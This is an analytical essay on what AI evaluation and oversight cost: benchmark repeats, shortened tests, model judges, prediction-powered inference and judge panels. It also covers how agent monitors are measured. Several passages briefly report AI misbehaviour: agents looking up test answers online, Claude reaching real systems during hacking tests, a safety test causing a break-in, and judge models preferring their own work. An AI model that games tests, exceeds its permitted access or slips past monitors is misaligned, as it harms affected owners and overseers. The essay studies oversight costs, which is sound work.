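HAL's $40,000 paid for one run of each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000.

The same article cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's performance fell from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when it had to succeed on all of eight runs. If the agent had had an independent 60 per cent chance of success on every run of every task, it would have passed fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks all eight times. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others, which a single run can't show.

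Even simple questions have this problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged small model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with settings that should have made it give the same answers each time. On 7.5 per cent of the problems, its answer was marked right in one test and wrong in the other, mostly because of how the server grouped requests. Anyone who had trained the model between the tests might have mistaken these changes for an effect of the training. The seven controls they recommend are cheap at this scale, costing them between nothing and $282 each, and less than $400 altogether.

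Eight repeats are not always necessary. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times on 72 of their problems, and each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them. Agents on this benchmark can check a proof before they submit it, which probably removes much of the randomness from their results. A tester could run a small sample several times and pay for full repeats only if the results vary.

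Repeats also leave some kinds of uncertainty untouched. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out which kinds more testing can reduce. In a simplified notation, their measure of how far a benchmark's ranking reflects lasting differences between models is:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/n + S/k + E/(n × k))

M is the real variation between models. T is the variation that arises because some models suit some tasks better than others, S is the equivalent variation for scaffolds, and E is the remaining noise. If the tester uses n tasks and k scaffolds, adding tasks shrinks T/n and the noise term towards zero but doesn't change S/k, which falls only if the tester adds scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, an infinite number of tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to 0.153. It would add no more than about 0.10 on any of HAL's nine benchmarks. If the tester only wants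 to rank complete products, each with its own scaffold, reliability is already above 0.93 on all nine.

### Shorter tests

Researchers have greatly shortened question-and-answer benchmarks with little loss of accuracy. HELM, a large collection of benchmarks that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later found that they could get nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another group reduced MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2 per cent. Most questions in a large benchmark add very little because thousands of them separate the same models in the same way.

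Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. Many contain only 50 to 300 tasks, so a hundredfold cut would leave three at most. Each remaining task still needs a full rollout, and its result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents have solved. A task with pass rate *p* gives information in proportion to *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at one half and falls to zero when every agent passes or every agent fails. The filter removes 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and still puts about nine pairs of agents out of ten in the right order. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the saving as roughly 2 to 3.5 times.

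Shi and colleagues reduce the cost of running each task instead. They trained two small classifiers on records of earlier agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and they stop a run once either classifier's confidence is high enough. In one example, an agent made the correct fix at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing it. Stopping early saved 13 to 26 per cent of steps and changed an agent's score by one or two points on average. Testers could combine this with a shorter list of tasks. However, the classifiers learned to predict failure from older agents, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from long runs. A newer model that can recover from problems that made older ones fail could be stopped too early and marked as a failure.

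Three other methods save more than 3.5 times, but each gives up something:

- Hardy and colleagues take about 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks. This costs $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set, and gives a reliability of about 0.71 for a general ranking. It says little about any one benchmark.
- Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, estimate a score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 20 well-chosen ones, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. They need detailed records from about a hundred earlier systems to do it.
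- Song and colleagues skip agent tasks altogether and predict agent scores from about 100 ordinary questions, for under 1 per cent of the cost. They order about 85 per cent of pairs correctly. Their evidence comes from only 14 models, and the link could break if a developer trained a model heavily on that kind of question.

All of these methods are much better suited to choosing between models than to safety testing. A ranking doesn't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Ndzomga finds that when the scaffold changes, shortened tests still predict rankings well but predict actual scores much less well. The filter also removes tasks that fewer than 30 per cent of agents have solved, which are the tasks that would reveal a new and dangerous ability.

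There is no general way to shorten tests that involve training models. PaperBench has a version that skips running the code. This version cuts the cost from about $9,500 to $4,200, but it doesn't check whether the agent's experiments work.

### Costs outside the computing bill

The totals so far exclude the cost of writing the tasks. For AutoformBench, specialists with at least a doctorate translated every statement into Lean, and a second expert and the research team reviewed each one. In some fields the materials are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would need to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, on a market where governments also bid.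 Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least 25 times HAL's total computing bill. One frontier developer suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would cost the tester much less but shift the risk to the owners of whatever software the model attacked.

Test environments take skilled labour too. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week, and Kapoor and colleagues had to build a system to manage hundreds of virtual machines. Mistakes are expensive. They paid for a full set of runs with one customer-service scaffold, then discovered that the scaffold contained examples from the test and had to discard the results. Some of their agents had also looked up the answers online. AutoformBench prevents this by cutting off the network, grading in a fresh copy of the workspace and sending accepted proofs through a second,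 independent checker.

A secure environment also protects people outside the test. A safety test caused the harm in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A tester in that position may have to pay for the investigation, repairs and lost working time, and possibly for legal claims by the people affected. There is no published figure for this kind of liability. In an invented example, a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $50 million of damage has an expected cost of $50,000, which is more than HAL spent on computing. A large developer could probably survive a $50 million loss, but a small nonprofit might not.

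### Who can afford it

These computing bills are tiny next to what a frontier developer spends on development compute. The rough estimate for Anthropic is $5.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $20,000 a minute. At that rate, HAL's first round cost as much as two minutes of development compute, AutoformBench six minutes, and HAL with eight repeats about 15 minutes. Developers also don't pay list prices for their own models. If Anthropic's gross margin was about 40 per cent, as reported for 2025, a dollar's worth of tokens cost the company about 60 cents to produce.

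Evaluation becomes a serious expense for a developer only when it combines many repeats, many model snapshots and large token budgets. HAL's benchmarks cost about $4,400 per model. Running them eight times costs $36,000, and doing that for 100 snapshots of the model costs $3.6 million. If the tester also raised the token budget twentyfold, as AISI did, and the agents used all of it, the total would be about $71 million. That is 1.3 per cent of Anthropic's estimated development compute for the half-year, but more than a fifth of the roughly $320 million that its safety work may have used. At that scale even a rich company has to choose which tests to run, and a team within it that has its own budget has to choose at a much lower level of spending. Arnal and colleagues, working with Meta's resources, repeated only 72 of their 341 problems, on two of their nine models, because of the cost.

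A single benchmark can exceed an outside evaluator's budget. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, which is what Anthropic spends on development in one minute. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost a university group more than $150,000. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get days instead of weeks, and that several of them may have to share one connection with a usage cap. Under those conditions, even a tester with a large grant couldn't give an agent 50 million tokens per task or run everything eight times before the release date.

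## Does cheaper automated evaluation raise or lower the share?

Evaluation spending is the price of a check multiplied by the number of checks a developer buys. When automation cuts the price, evaluation's share of the budget can rise or fall, depending on how many more checks the developer buys at the lower price and how fast the rest of its budget grows.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer spends $100 million, of which $5 million goes to evaluation, and the price of a check falls to a tenth. The other $95 million stays the same. With a constant elasticity ε, the number of checks rises by a factor of 10^ε while each one costs a tenth as much, so:

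new evaluation spending = $5 million × 10^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity | Checks bought | Evaluation spending | Evaluation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | as many as before | $0.5m | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | $1.6m | 1.6% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | $5m | 5% |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | $15.8m | 14% |

A developer can spend a smaller share on evaluation and still test more. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, it runs three times as many checks as before while its share falls by two-thirds.

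The share depends just as much on the rest of the budget. If other spending quadruples to $380 million and the elasticity is 1, evaluation still gets $5 million and its share drops to 1.3 per cent. Keeping the share at 5 per cent would take an elasticity of about 1.6. Fourfold growth is realistic for a frontier developer. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was more than six times its quarterly average for the first nine months of 2025.

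A tenfold cut in the price of a whole evaluation is less realistic, because automation doesn't reduce every part of the cost. In a hypothetical evaluation costing $100, $40 goes on running the model, $30 on grading and $30 on the people who design the test and interpret the results. Cutting the grading cost tenfold brings the total down to $73. Cutting the running cost tenfold as well brings it to $37, of which $30 is labour. If the price falls to $37 and other spending stays fixed, the share is 3 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 8 per cent with an elasticity of 1.5, a much narrower range than in the table.

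### Cheaper tokens, but not cheaper tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, based on Epoch AI's benchmark records and archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The central estimates are 5.3-fold for GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and its margin of error includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

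These estimates use only the models that offered the best value when they appeared. The falls were slower across all models, at 3.8-fold for GPQA-Diamond and 7-fold for AIME.

Part of the fall in prices came from competition, which lowers what customers pay but not what it costs to run a model, so it doesn't help a developer testing its own model. Prices for open-weight models track underlying costs more closely, because competing hosts can't charge much above cost. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

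But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models are larger and write much more reasoning before they answer. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified once stayed roughly constant, though it reached thousands of dollars for some models. The cost of testing the top-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the better score costs ten times as much.

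The two trends affect different parts of evaluation spending. A developer testing its newest model has to run that model, however many tokens it uses, so the lower price of last year's abilities doesn't save it money. But the developer can choose which model does the grading and monitoring. It can keep a judge of the same ability and pay a fraction of the previous year's price each year, as long as that judge is still good enough to assess the newer model.

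Rising test costs don't necessarily raise the evaluation share either. Gundlach and colleagues point out that evaluation costs are probably tied to the cost of reinforcement learning, which also needs many rollouts. If rollouts get more expensive, evaluation and training costs go up together, and the ratio between them may hardly change.

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk given less than a year after the first reasoning models appeared, Cottier argues that evaluation is most expensive just when it is most useful. Reasoning models do better when users spend more on running them, so measuring the best a new model can do may cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. The same abilities soon become cheap and available to many more people, so anyone who skipped the expensive tests may be unprepared.

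Cottier estimates that prices fall 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues think the top of that range is far too high, partly because it is based on prices per token and so leaves out the extra tokens that reasoning models use. But even if prices fell only five- to tenfold a year, a $1 million test would cost $100,000 to $200,000 a year later, and by then the ability being tested would be just as cheap for anyone who wanted to misuse it.

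### What a model judge costs

On PaperBench, the benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, grading takes about a seventh of the total bill with a small judge model and two-thirds with a large one. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the cost of grading one attempt at one paper as $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini and about $830 with its larger model o1. Grading all 20 papers therefore costs $1,320 or about $16,600, on top of about $8,000 in tokens for the agent's own attempts.

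PaperBench has an average of 416 criteria per paper, so the small judge costs about 16 cents per criterion and the large one about $2. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, those amounts would pay for six seconds and 72 seconds of an expert's time. No expert could check in six seconds whether code correctly implements a method. In 72 seconds, one who knew the paper well might manage the easier criteria. If an expert averaged five minutes per criterion, grading one paper would take about 35 hours and cost nearly $3,500, about four times as much as the large judge and more than 50 times as much as the small one.

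Grading costs only $10 per paper in the smaller version of PaperBench that skips running the agent's code.

When judges get cheaper, a developer can buy a better judge instead of more grading. If the price of o1's level of ability fell five- to tenfold in a year, grading a paper at that level would cost $83 to $166, not far above what the small judge costs now. A developer that switched from the small judge would spend slightly more than before on the same number of checks. Someone who counted only the checks would conclude that the lower price had not affected its demand.

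Monitoring can be cheaper still when a model checks its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it would be, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This costs little because the server still holds the processed conversation in memory, so the model only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

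At GPT-5's list prices, a separate monitor that reads a 20,000-token conversation and writes a 100-token verdict costs about 2.6 cents. Self-assessment costs about 0.35 cents, because the conversation is already in memory and is billed at a tenth of the normal input price. For a million conversations, the totals are about $26,000 and $3,500.

The automated check can also add to the cost of human review. Zhang and colleagues report that on Claude Fable 5 the method catches 78 per cent of what a stronger classifier flags, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a million harmless conversations, that rate would produce 10,000 false alarms. If a person spent five minutes on each, at $50 an hour, the reviews would cost about $42,000, or twelve times as much as the automated checks. A developer can have a stronger model screen the flagged conversations before a person reviews them, but running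 that model adds its own cost, which is another reason the total bill falls less than the price of the first check.

### Automated behaviour tests

Testing how a model behaves used to require a person to invent situations, play the user and read the replies. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri gives most of this work to other models. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as a model discovering fraud at the company using it. An auditor model then plays the users and simulates the tools over many turns of conversation with the model under test. A judge model scores the conversation.

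Anthropic says that a researcher can test a hypothesis about a model's behaviour this way with "only minutes of hands-on effort". *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for a current version of the tool, describes how to choose a different model for each role. Its example uses a small, cheap model as the target and a much more expensive one as the judge, so the cost of a test depends on much more than the price of the target.

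*Petri*, a third-party summary page, describes how Anthropic used Petri 2.0 to compare Claude Mythos Preview with other developers' models. The test used a fixed set of 362 scenarios, with two models as auditors and three as judges. Since all three judges scored every transcript, one run through the scenarios required at least 1,086 gradings.

The computing for such a run can still cost little. Suppose each conversation lasts 20 turns, each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, and the auditor and the target both reread the record every turn. Together they read 420,000 tokens and write 20,000. Three judges then read the finished record and write 1,000 tokens each. At GPT-5's list prices without discounts, this comes to about 83 cents per scenario and $300 for all 362, the price of three hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. With newer models at several times those prices, the run would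 still cost only a few thousand dollars.

The elasticity could well be above 1 for this kind of test, because researchers might want to try an almost unlimited number of situations and the main cost used to be their time. But the sums are too small to affect the share much. Running the $300 set of scenarios on 100 snapshots of a model would cost $30,000.

### More agents, more to check

Developers have less choice about how many agent actions to monitor than about how many tests to run before a release, because the number of actions depends on how much work they give to agents. Wheatley reports that Anthropic measures its oversight of agents because people increasingly delegate work to agents, which then delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. If an agent splits a job among 24 sub-agents and each takes 50 steps, one instruction from a person produces 1,200 actions to check.

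Anthropic published its measure of agent oversight in September 2026. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a detailed summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists its three parts:

- **Coverage** is the percentage of agents' actions that pass through a monitor. It was 100 per cent in August.
- **Review latency** is how long it takes for a review to happen.
- **Escalation rate** is how often the system steps in. It blocked 0.002 per cent of actions.

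About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used platform. At one action a minute each, they would take about 1.3 billion actions in a month, which is consistent with the more than a billion decisions the company's blocking system made in August.

A monitor with 100 per cent coverage checks every action but could still miss most of the bad ones. The low blocking rate could come from well-behaved agents or from a lax monitor. According to Park's summary, outsiders would need to know how often the system catches known kinds of misbehaviour, and would need independent testers to try to get past it.

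The elasticity also depends on how much a company already monitors. If it monitors only a tenth of its agents' actions, a lower price may persuade it to monitor the rest. Once it monitors everything, a lower price can't increase coverage, so its oversight spending falls with the price unless it uses the saving for more thorough checks.

More agent activity increases the bill, but it doesn't necessarily increase the share. If monitoring adds a fraction *v* to the cost of agents' work, and that work makes up a fraction *a* of all spending other than oversight, then:

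oversight share = *va* ÷ (1 + *va*)

If *v* is 0.2, roughly OpenAI's estimate for the inference it monitors, and agents' work takes 10 per cent of other spending, the oversight share is 2 per cent. If agents' work grows to 50 per cent of other spending, the share rises to 9 per cent. But a company that doubles both its agents' work and the rest of its spending keeps the same share, even though it checks twice as many actions. If checks become ten times cheaper while agents' work grows from 10 to 50 per cent, the share falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

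Human oversight is harder to make cheaper. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. In *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026) cites Anthropic's report on its own workforce, in which the share of agent sessions spent on "meta work" rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Meta work includes checking output and building monitors, but also managing other agents and writing standing instructions, so the rise can't be attributed to oversight alone. The figure also measures sessions rather than spending. Still, it is some evidence that supervising agents can take up a growing part of a company's work while the price of each automated check falls.

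### What the evidence says about elasticity

Estimating the elasticity of demand for evaluation requires both prices and quantities, but the published figures give only one or the other. Gundlach and colleagues collected prices and token counts but didn't record how many tests anyone bought. Anthropic's oversight figures count actions and reviews without giving their cost. OpenAI's monitoring estimate is a cost at a single point in time.

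The cost of benchmark runs stayed flat because the number of tokens used rose enough to cancel out the lower price per token. The extra tokens came mainly from the design of the newer models. A tester who ran the same 500 tasks on each new model would have seen the same pattern without deciding to buy more testing, so the flat cost doesn't show that the elasticity is about 1.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows a similar problem with the quantities. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests, and found three. After a fourth turned up in transcripts the scan had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million, more than 3,400 times as many. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet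 access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The wider search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

Cheap automation made a search of that size practical. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per review, Claude's part would have cost $460,000, compared with $24 million for having it read everything. But the price of a review can't have changed much between the first results on 30 July and the second report on 9 September. Anthropic searched more because it had found that the first search was inadequate. Economists would call this a shift in demand, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how the company responds to prices.

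The answer can depend on whether tests are counted in total or per model version. Suppose the price of a test falls fivefold in a year and a developer runs eight times as many tests. The apparent elasticity is ln 8 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.3, which suggests that cheaper tests raise spending. Now suppose the developer also trained twice as many model versions that year, for unrelated reasons. The number of tests per version rose only fourfold, so the elasticity is ln 4 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.86. The lower price reduced spending on each version, and the developer's total bill rose only because it had more versions to test.

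A good estimate would therefore need a developer's records of prices and tests, along with the number of models and agents it had to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that could supply part of this data. They would track whether oversight keeps pace as AI takes over more of AI research, and how much research spending goes to capital, including computing, rather than labour. The spending split would help show whether companies are replacing people with machines, but a company-wide total would not isolate evaluation.

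There is no estimate to go on, but cheaper automation would by itself most likely lower the share. Routine monitoring is probably one of the largest evaluation expenses, and a company that already monitors every action has limited use for more of it. Companies would probably run more of some behaviour tests as prices fall, but those tests cost too little to offset the savings on monitoring. Spending that automation has not made cheaper could keep the share up, especially spending on long runs of the newest models and on staff time to review what the monitors find.

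## How far can cheap automated checks replace human judgement?

A model judge can give hundreds of verdicts for the price of one from an expert, but extra verdicts don't correct its systematic mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 77 per cent of a model's answers when only 72 per cent deserve to pass. After 30,000 verdicts, the tester has an estimate of 77 per cent, give or take half a point, which is still five points too high.

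People can grade a small sample to measure how far off the automated judge is. A tester who pays for both human and automated grading from one budget needs to know how many human labels this takes, and how much that number changes as automated grading gets cheaper.

### Correcting the judge

The standard method is called *prediction-powered inference*. A judge grades a large number of items, N. Qualified people grade a much smaller number, n, which the judge grades as well. The estimate is then:

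estimated score = judge's average over N items + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over n items

In the example, the judge's average is 77 per cent and people mark the shared items five points lower than the judge does, so the estimate is 72 per cent. The estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, if the human-graded items are a random sample and the human verdicts are correct. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out this method and tested it on real data from several fields. In every case, the range calculated from uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value.

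The remaining uncertainty has two parts:

variance = a/N + b/n

Here a measures how much the judge's grades vary from item to item, and b measures how much the difference between the human and judge grades varies. If a judge always gave exactly five marks too many out of 100, b would be zero, and a single human grade would be enough to correct the judge. Correcting a judge whose mistakes are hard to predict takes many more human grades.

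### The cheapest mix

Let m be the price of a machine verdict and h the price of a human label. At the cheapest mix, an extra dollar must reduce the variance by the same amount whichever way the tester spends it. An extra dollar of machine verdicts reduces it by about a/(m × N²), and an extra dollar of human labels by b/(h × n²). Setting these equal and rearranging gives:

spending on people ÷ spending on machines = √((b × h) ÷ (a × m))

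In this example, a = 0.2, b = 0.1, a human label costs $20 and a machine verdict costs $0.05. These variances correspond to a model that gets about 72 per cent of its tasks right and a judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time, with the judge's mistakes split evenly between too harsh and too generous. The ratio of spending on human labels to spending on machine verdicts is √200, or about 14, so human labels account for 93 per cent of the budget. The table shows what it costs to measure the score to within about two percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

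| | Human labels | Machine verdicts | Total cost | Spent on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 2,000 | none | $40,000 | 100% |
| Verdicts at $0.05 | 1,070 | 30,300 | $22,900 | 93% |
| Verdicts at $0.005 | 1,020 | 91,400 | $20,900 | 98% |
| Free verdicts | 1,000 | unlimited | $20,000 | 100% |

Using the automated judge saves 43 per cent. After that, a tenfold fall in its price saves only another 9 per cent, and making it free would save 13 per cent. At a tenth of the original price, the tester buys three times as many machine verdicts but only 5 per cent fewer human labels.

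Accuracy is worth much more than a low price. A judge that halved b would cut the total cost from $22,900 to $12,100. Even at ten times the price, or $0.50 a verdict, the total would be $17,300.

A smaller share of the money goes to people when the judge is expensive. The large judge for PaperBench costs about $2 per criterion, and five minutes of an expert's time costs about $8. With the same a and b, 59 per cent of the money would go to people.

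Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve a slightly different version of the problem, in which the judge grades every item and people grade a random fraction of the same items. Their formula for the best fraction is:

fraction graded by people = √((m ÷ h) × E ÷ (V − E))

V is the variance of the human verdicts and E is the average squared difference between those verdicts and the judge's. With the numbers above, people should grade 5 per cent of the items, and their grading takes 95 per cent of the money. When E is nearly as large as V, the formula no longer applies and the tester should have people grade everything.

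A tester also has to work out in advance how many labels the study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers often treat predictions as trusted labels, which makes a study look more precise than it will be. In the example, a tester who counted all 31,000 or so verdicts as human verdicts would expect a margin of half a point but get a margin of two points.

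### When the judge is no better than the model

In the worked example, the judge makes mistakes on 10 per cent of items, while the model fails on 28 per cent. A developer testing its best model may not have a judge that is so much more reliable than the model.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that a judge can save in this situation. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited free verdicts, the best possible correction stretches each human label by a factor of:

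1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model is. The factor is then at most two, so the tester still needs at least half as many human labels as without a judge.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If the judge misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, half of the answers it rejects are right. ρ² is about 0.2, so the judge saves 20 per cent of the labels. If it catches all 100 wrong answers but rejects 100 right ones, it saves 44 per cent. In both cases it agrees with the truth 90 per cent of the time. The same agreement rate would save 56 per cent on the model that scored 72 per cent, because there are more failures for the judge to find.

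These savings depend on giving the judge's verdicts the right weight. In the 50–50 case, the simple correction would be worse than ignoring the judge, because the human–judge difference has a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.09 for the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight chosen from the data. The weight is near zero when the judge is unhelpful, so the method is essentially never worse than using people alone.

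The proof assumes that each verdict is pass or fail, that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the estimate has to be right on average without any prior knowledge of where the judge goes wrong. Relaxing the pass-or-fail assumption doesn't help much, because Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, under the standard correction. They also showed that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four.

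In most of their experiments, the savings factor was below the limit of two. On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the answer key for another. The factor was often well below two and exceeded it only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the factor came close to two for some models when GPT-4 was the judge, but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its single best answer raised the savings on MMLU, but not above two for models at or near the judge's level. All these models are now old, so a new experiment might give different factors, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used.

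An uncorrected judge can also put models in the wrong order. If the judge's own answers serve as the key, a better model loses marks wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that on two-option questions, if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does, the judge ranks the models in the exact reverse of their true order. The effect was less extreme on real data, but Llama 3 70B, as judge, still ranked the ten best models badly out of order, despite answering 79 per cent of MMLU correctly.

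An automated judge that agrees with people 95 per cent of the time can still rank two models in the wrong order. It could score one model five points too high and the other five points too low. Without further evidence, only a gap of more than ten points would safely show which model is better, and the best models often differ by two or three.

### Ways around the limit

The most important exception is work that is easier to check than to do. Lean can verify a proof that took an agent millions of tokens to find, and a test suite can show whether a program works. Neither needs people to grade the results. People still have to write the tasks, but the tester pays for them once and can reuse them on every later model.

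Testers can also choose which items people grade. Angelopoulos and colleagues send each item to the expensive rater with a probability proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that item, and always send it when the expected error is high enough. They then give more weight to items that were less likely to be selected, which keeps the estimate right on average. To estimate how often GPT-4's answers beat Claude 2.1's, their method needed about 40 per cent of the budget required to use the expensive rater alone.

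That saving is larger than a factor of two, but it doesn't show that a judge can replace people to the same extent, because the "expensive rater" was itself a model. Its ratings were the majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap judge was a small model trained to predict that vote. On a question-answering dataset with real human labels, the method still saved money, but choosing the items did little better than picking them at random, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty varied too little to show which items it was likely to get wrong.

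Another approach builds the judge's known error rates into the estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this with the judge's rates of true and false positives, and notes that most existing systems either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes. A tester would need few new human labels if it could reuse error rates measured on an older model. But a judge that catches 90 per cent of an old model's mistakes may catch far fewer of a new model's, particularly if the new mistakes are subtler, and the tester would need new human labels to check.

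Researchers have also tried to make the judges themselves less biased. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a judge gives a verdict, criticises it for a named bias and then judges again. This worked better than the two alternatives for most combinations of model and bias, and it rarely made the judge worse. It is probably worth doing, because it needs only a few more model calls and, by the arithmetic above, any reduction in b is valuable.

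LLM judges often prefer long answers, but a tester needs human labels to know whether correcting for length will help. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that the correction helps on a dataset where length is unrelated to quality. On a set of summaries that people had scored, length had a correlation of 0.79 with the human score, and correcting for it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

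Human labels have problems too. *EuroExec* (2026), in which experts graded models' answers on business decisions, acknowledges that a different group of experts would have produced different numbers. Adding new models also gets harder over time, as the organisation loses access to the people who graded the old ones. A developer may therefore have to pay the whole amount again for every model, a cost that the $20 in the worked example leaves out.

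### Adding more judges

If one judge is unreliable, a tester might ask nine and take the average or the majority. This works very well when they make unrelated mistakes. When their errors have an average correlation of r, and each judge's error has variance v, the average of k judges has an error variance of:

v × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding judges shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/r.

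Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation r between nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

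The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 per cent of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right roughly 94 per cent of the time. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges.

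Other tasks give somewhat lower correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on which of two answers was better and found a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. On a safety dataset, they were equivalent to only 2.9. Choosing judges from different model families or giving them different prompts didn't remove the shared errors.

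Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested up to 32 models on the same kind of sentence task as Kohli and found that together they were worth about two independent votes. The 32 models reproduced the spread of opinion among people, which matters when there is no single right answer, about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. The composition of a small panel mattered more than its size. Replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

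Correlated judges can still save money on human labels. In the worked example, suppose several judges grade every item, each charging $0.05 per item, and the tester averages their grades. The table shows the cost of reaching the same precision as before, with a kept at 0.2 for simplicity.

| Judges per item | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22,900 | $22,900 |
| 5 | $7,300 | $15,300 |
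| 9 | $6,000 | $15,800 |
| 32 | $6,700 | $21,600 |

With correlated errors, five judges are the cheapest choice, and using 32 costs nearly as much as using one. The table also assumes that all the judges are equally good. If one is clearly better than the rest, as in Kohli's tests, the tester may do as well with that one alone. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) found a similar pattern with judges of debate speeches. Pooling weak judges improved the results by about five points, while pooling strong ones made no difference.

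### Models that prefer their own work

Shared errors are a particular problem when the judge and the model under test are related, because the judge may favour answers like its own, a bias called self-preference.

A model's bias toward its own output is hard to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. A clear test needs human work that is known to be better than the model's. Epoch AI has such comparisons because it grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met those standards on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer that replaced Epoch's graders with one of these models would have received a more favourable result and might have concluded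 that it could automate the tasks.

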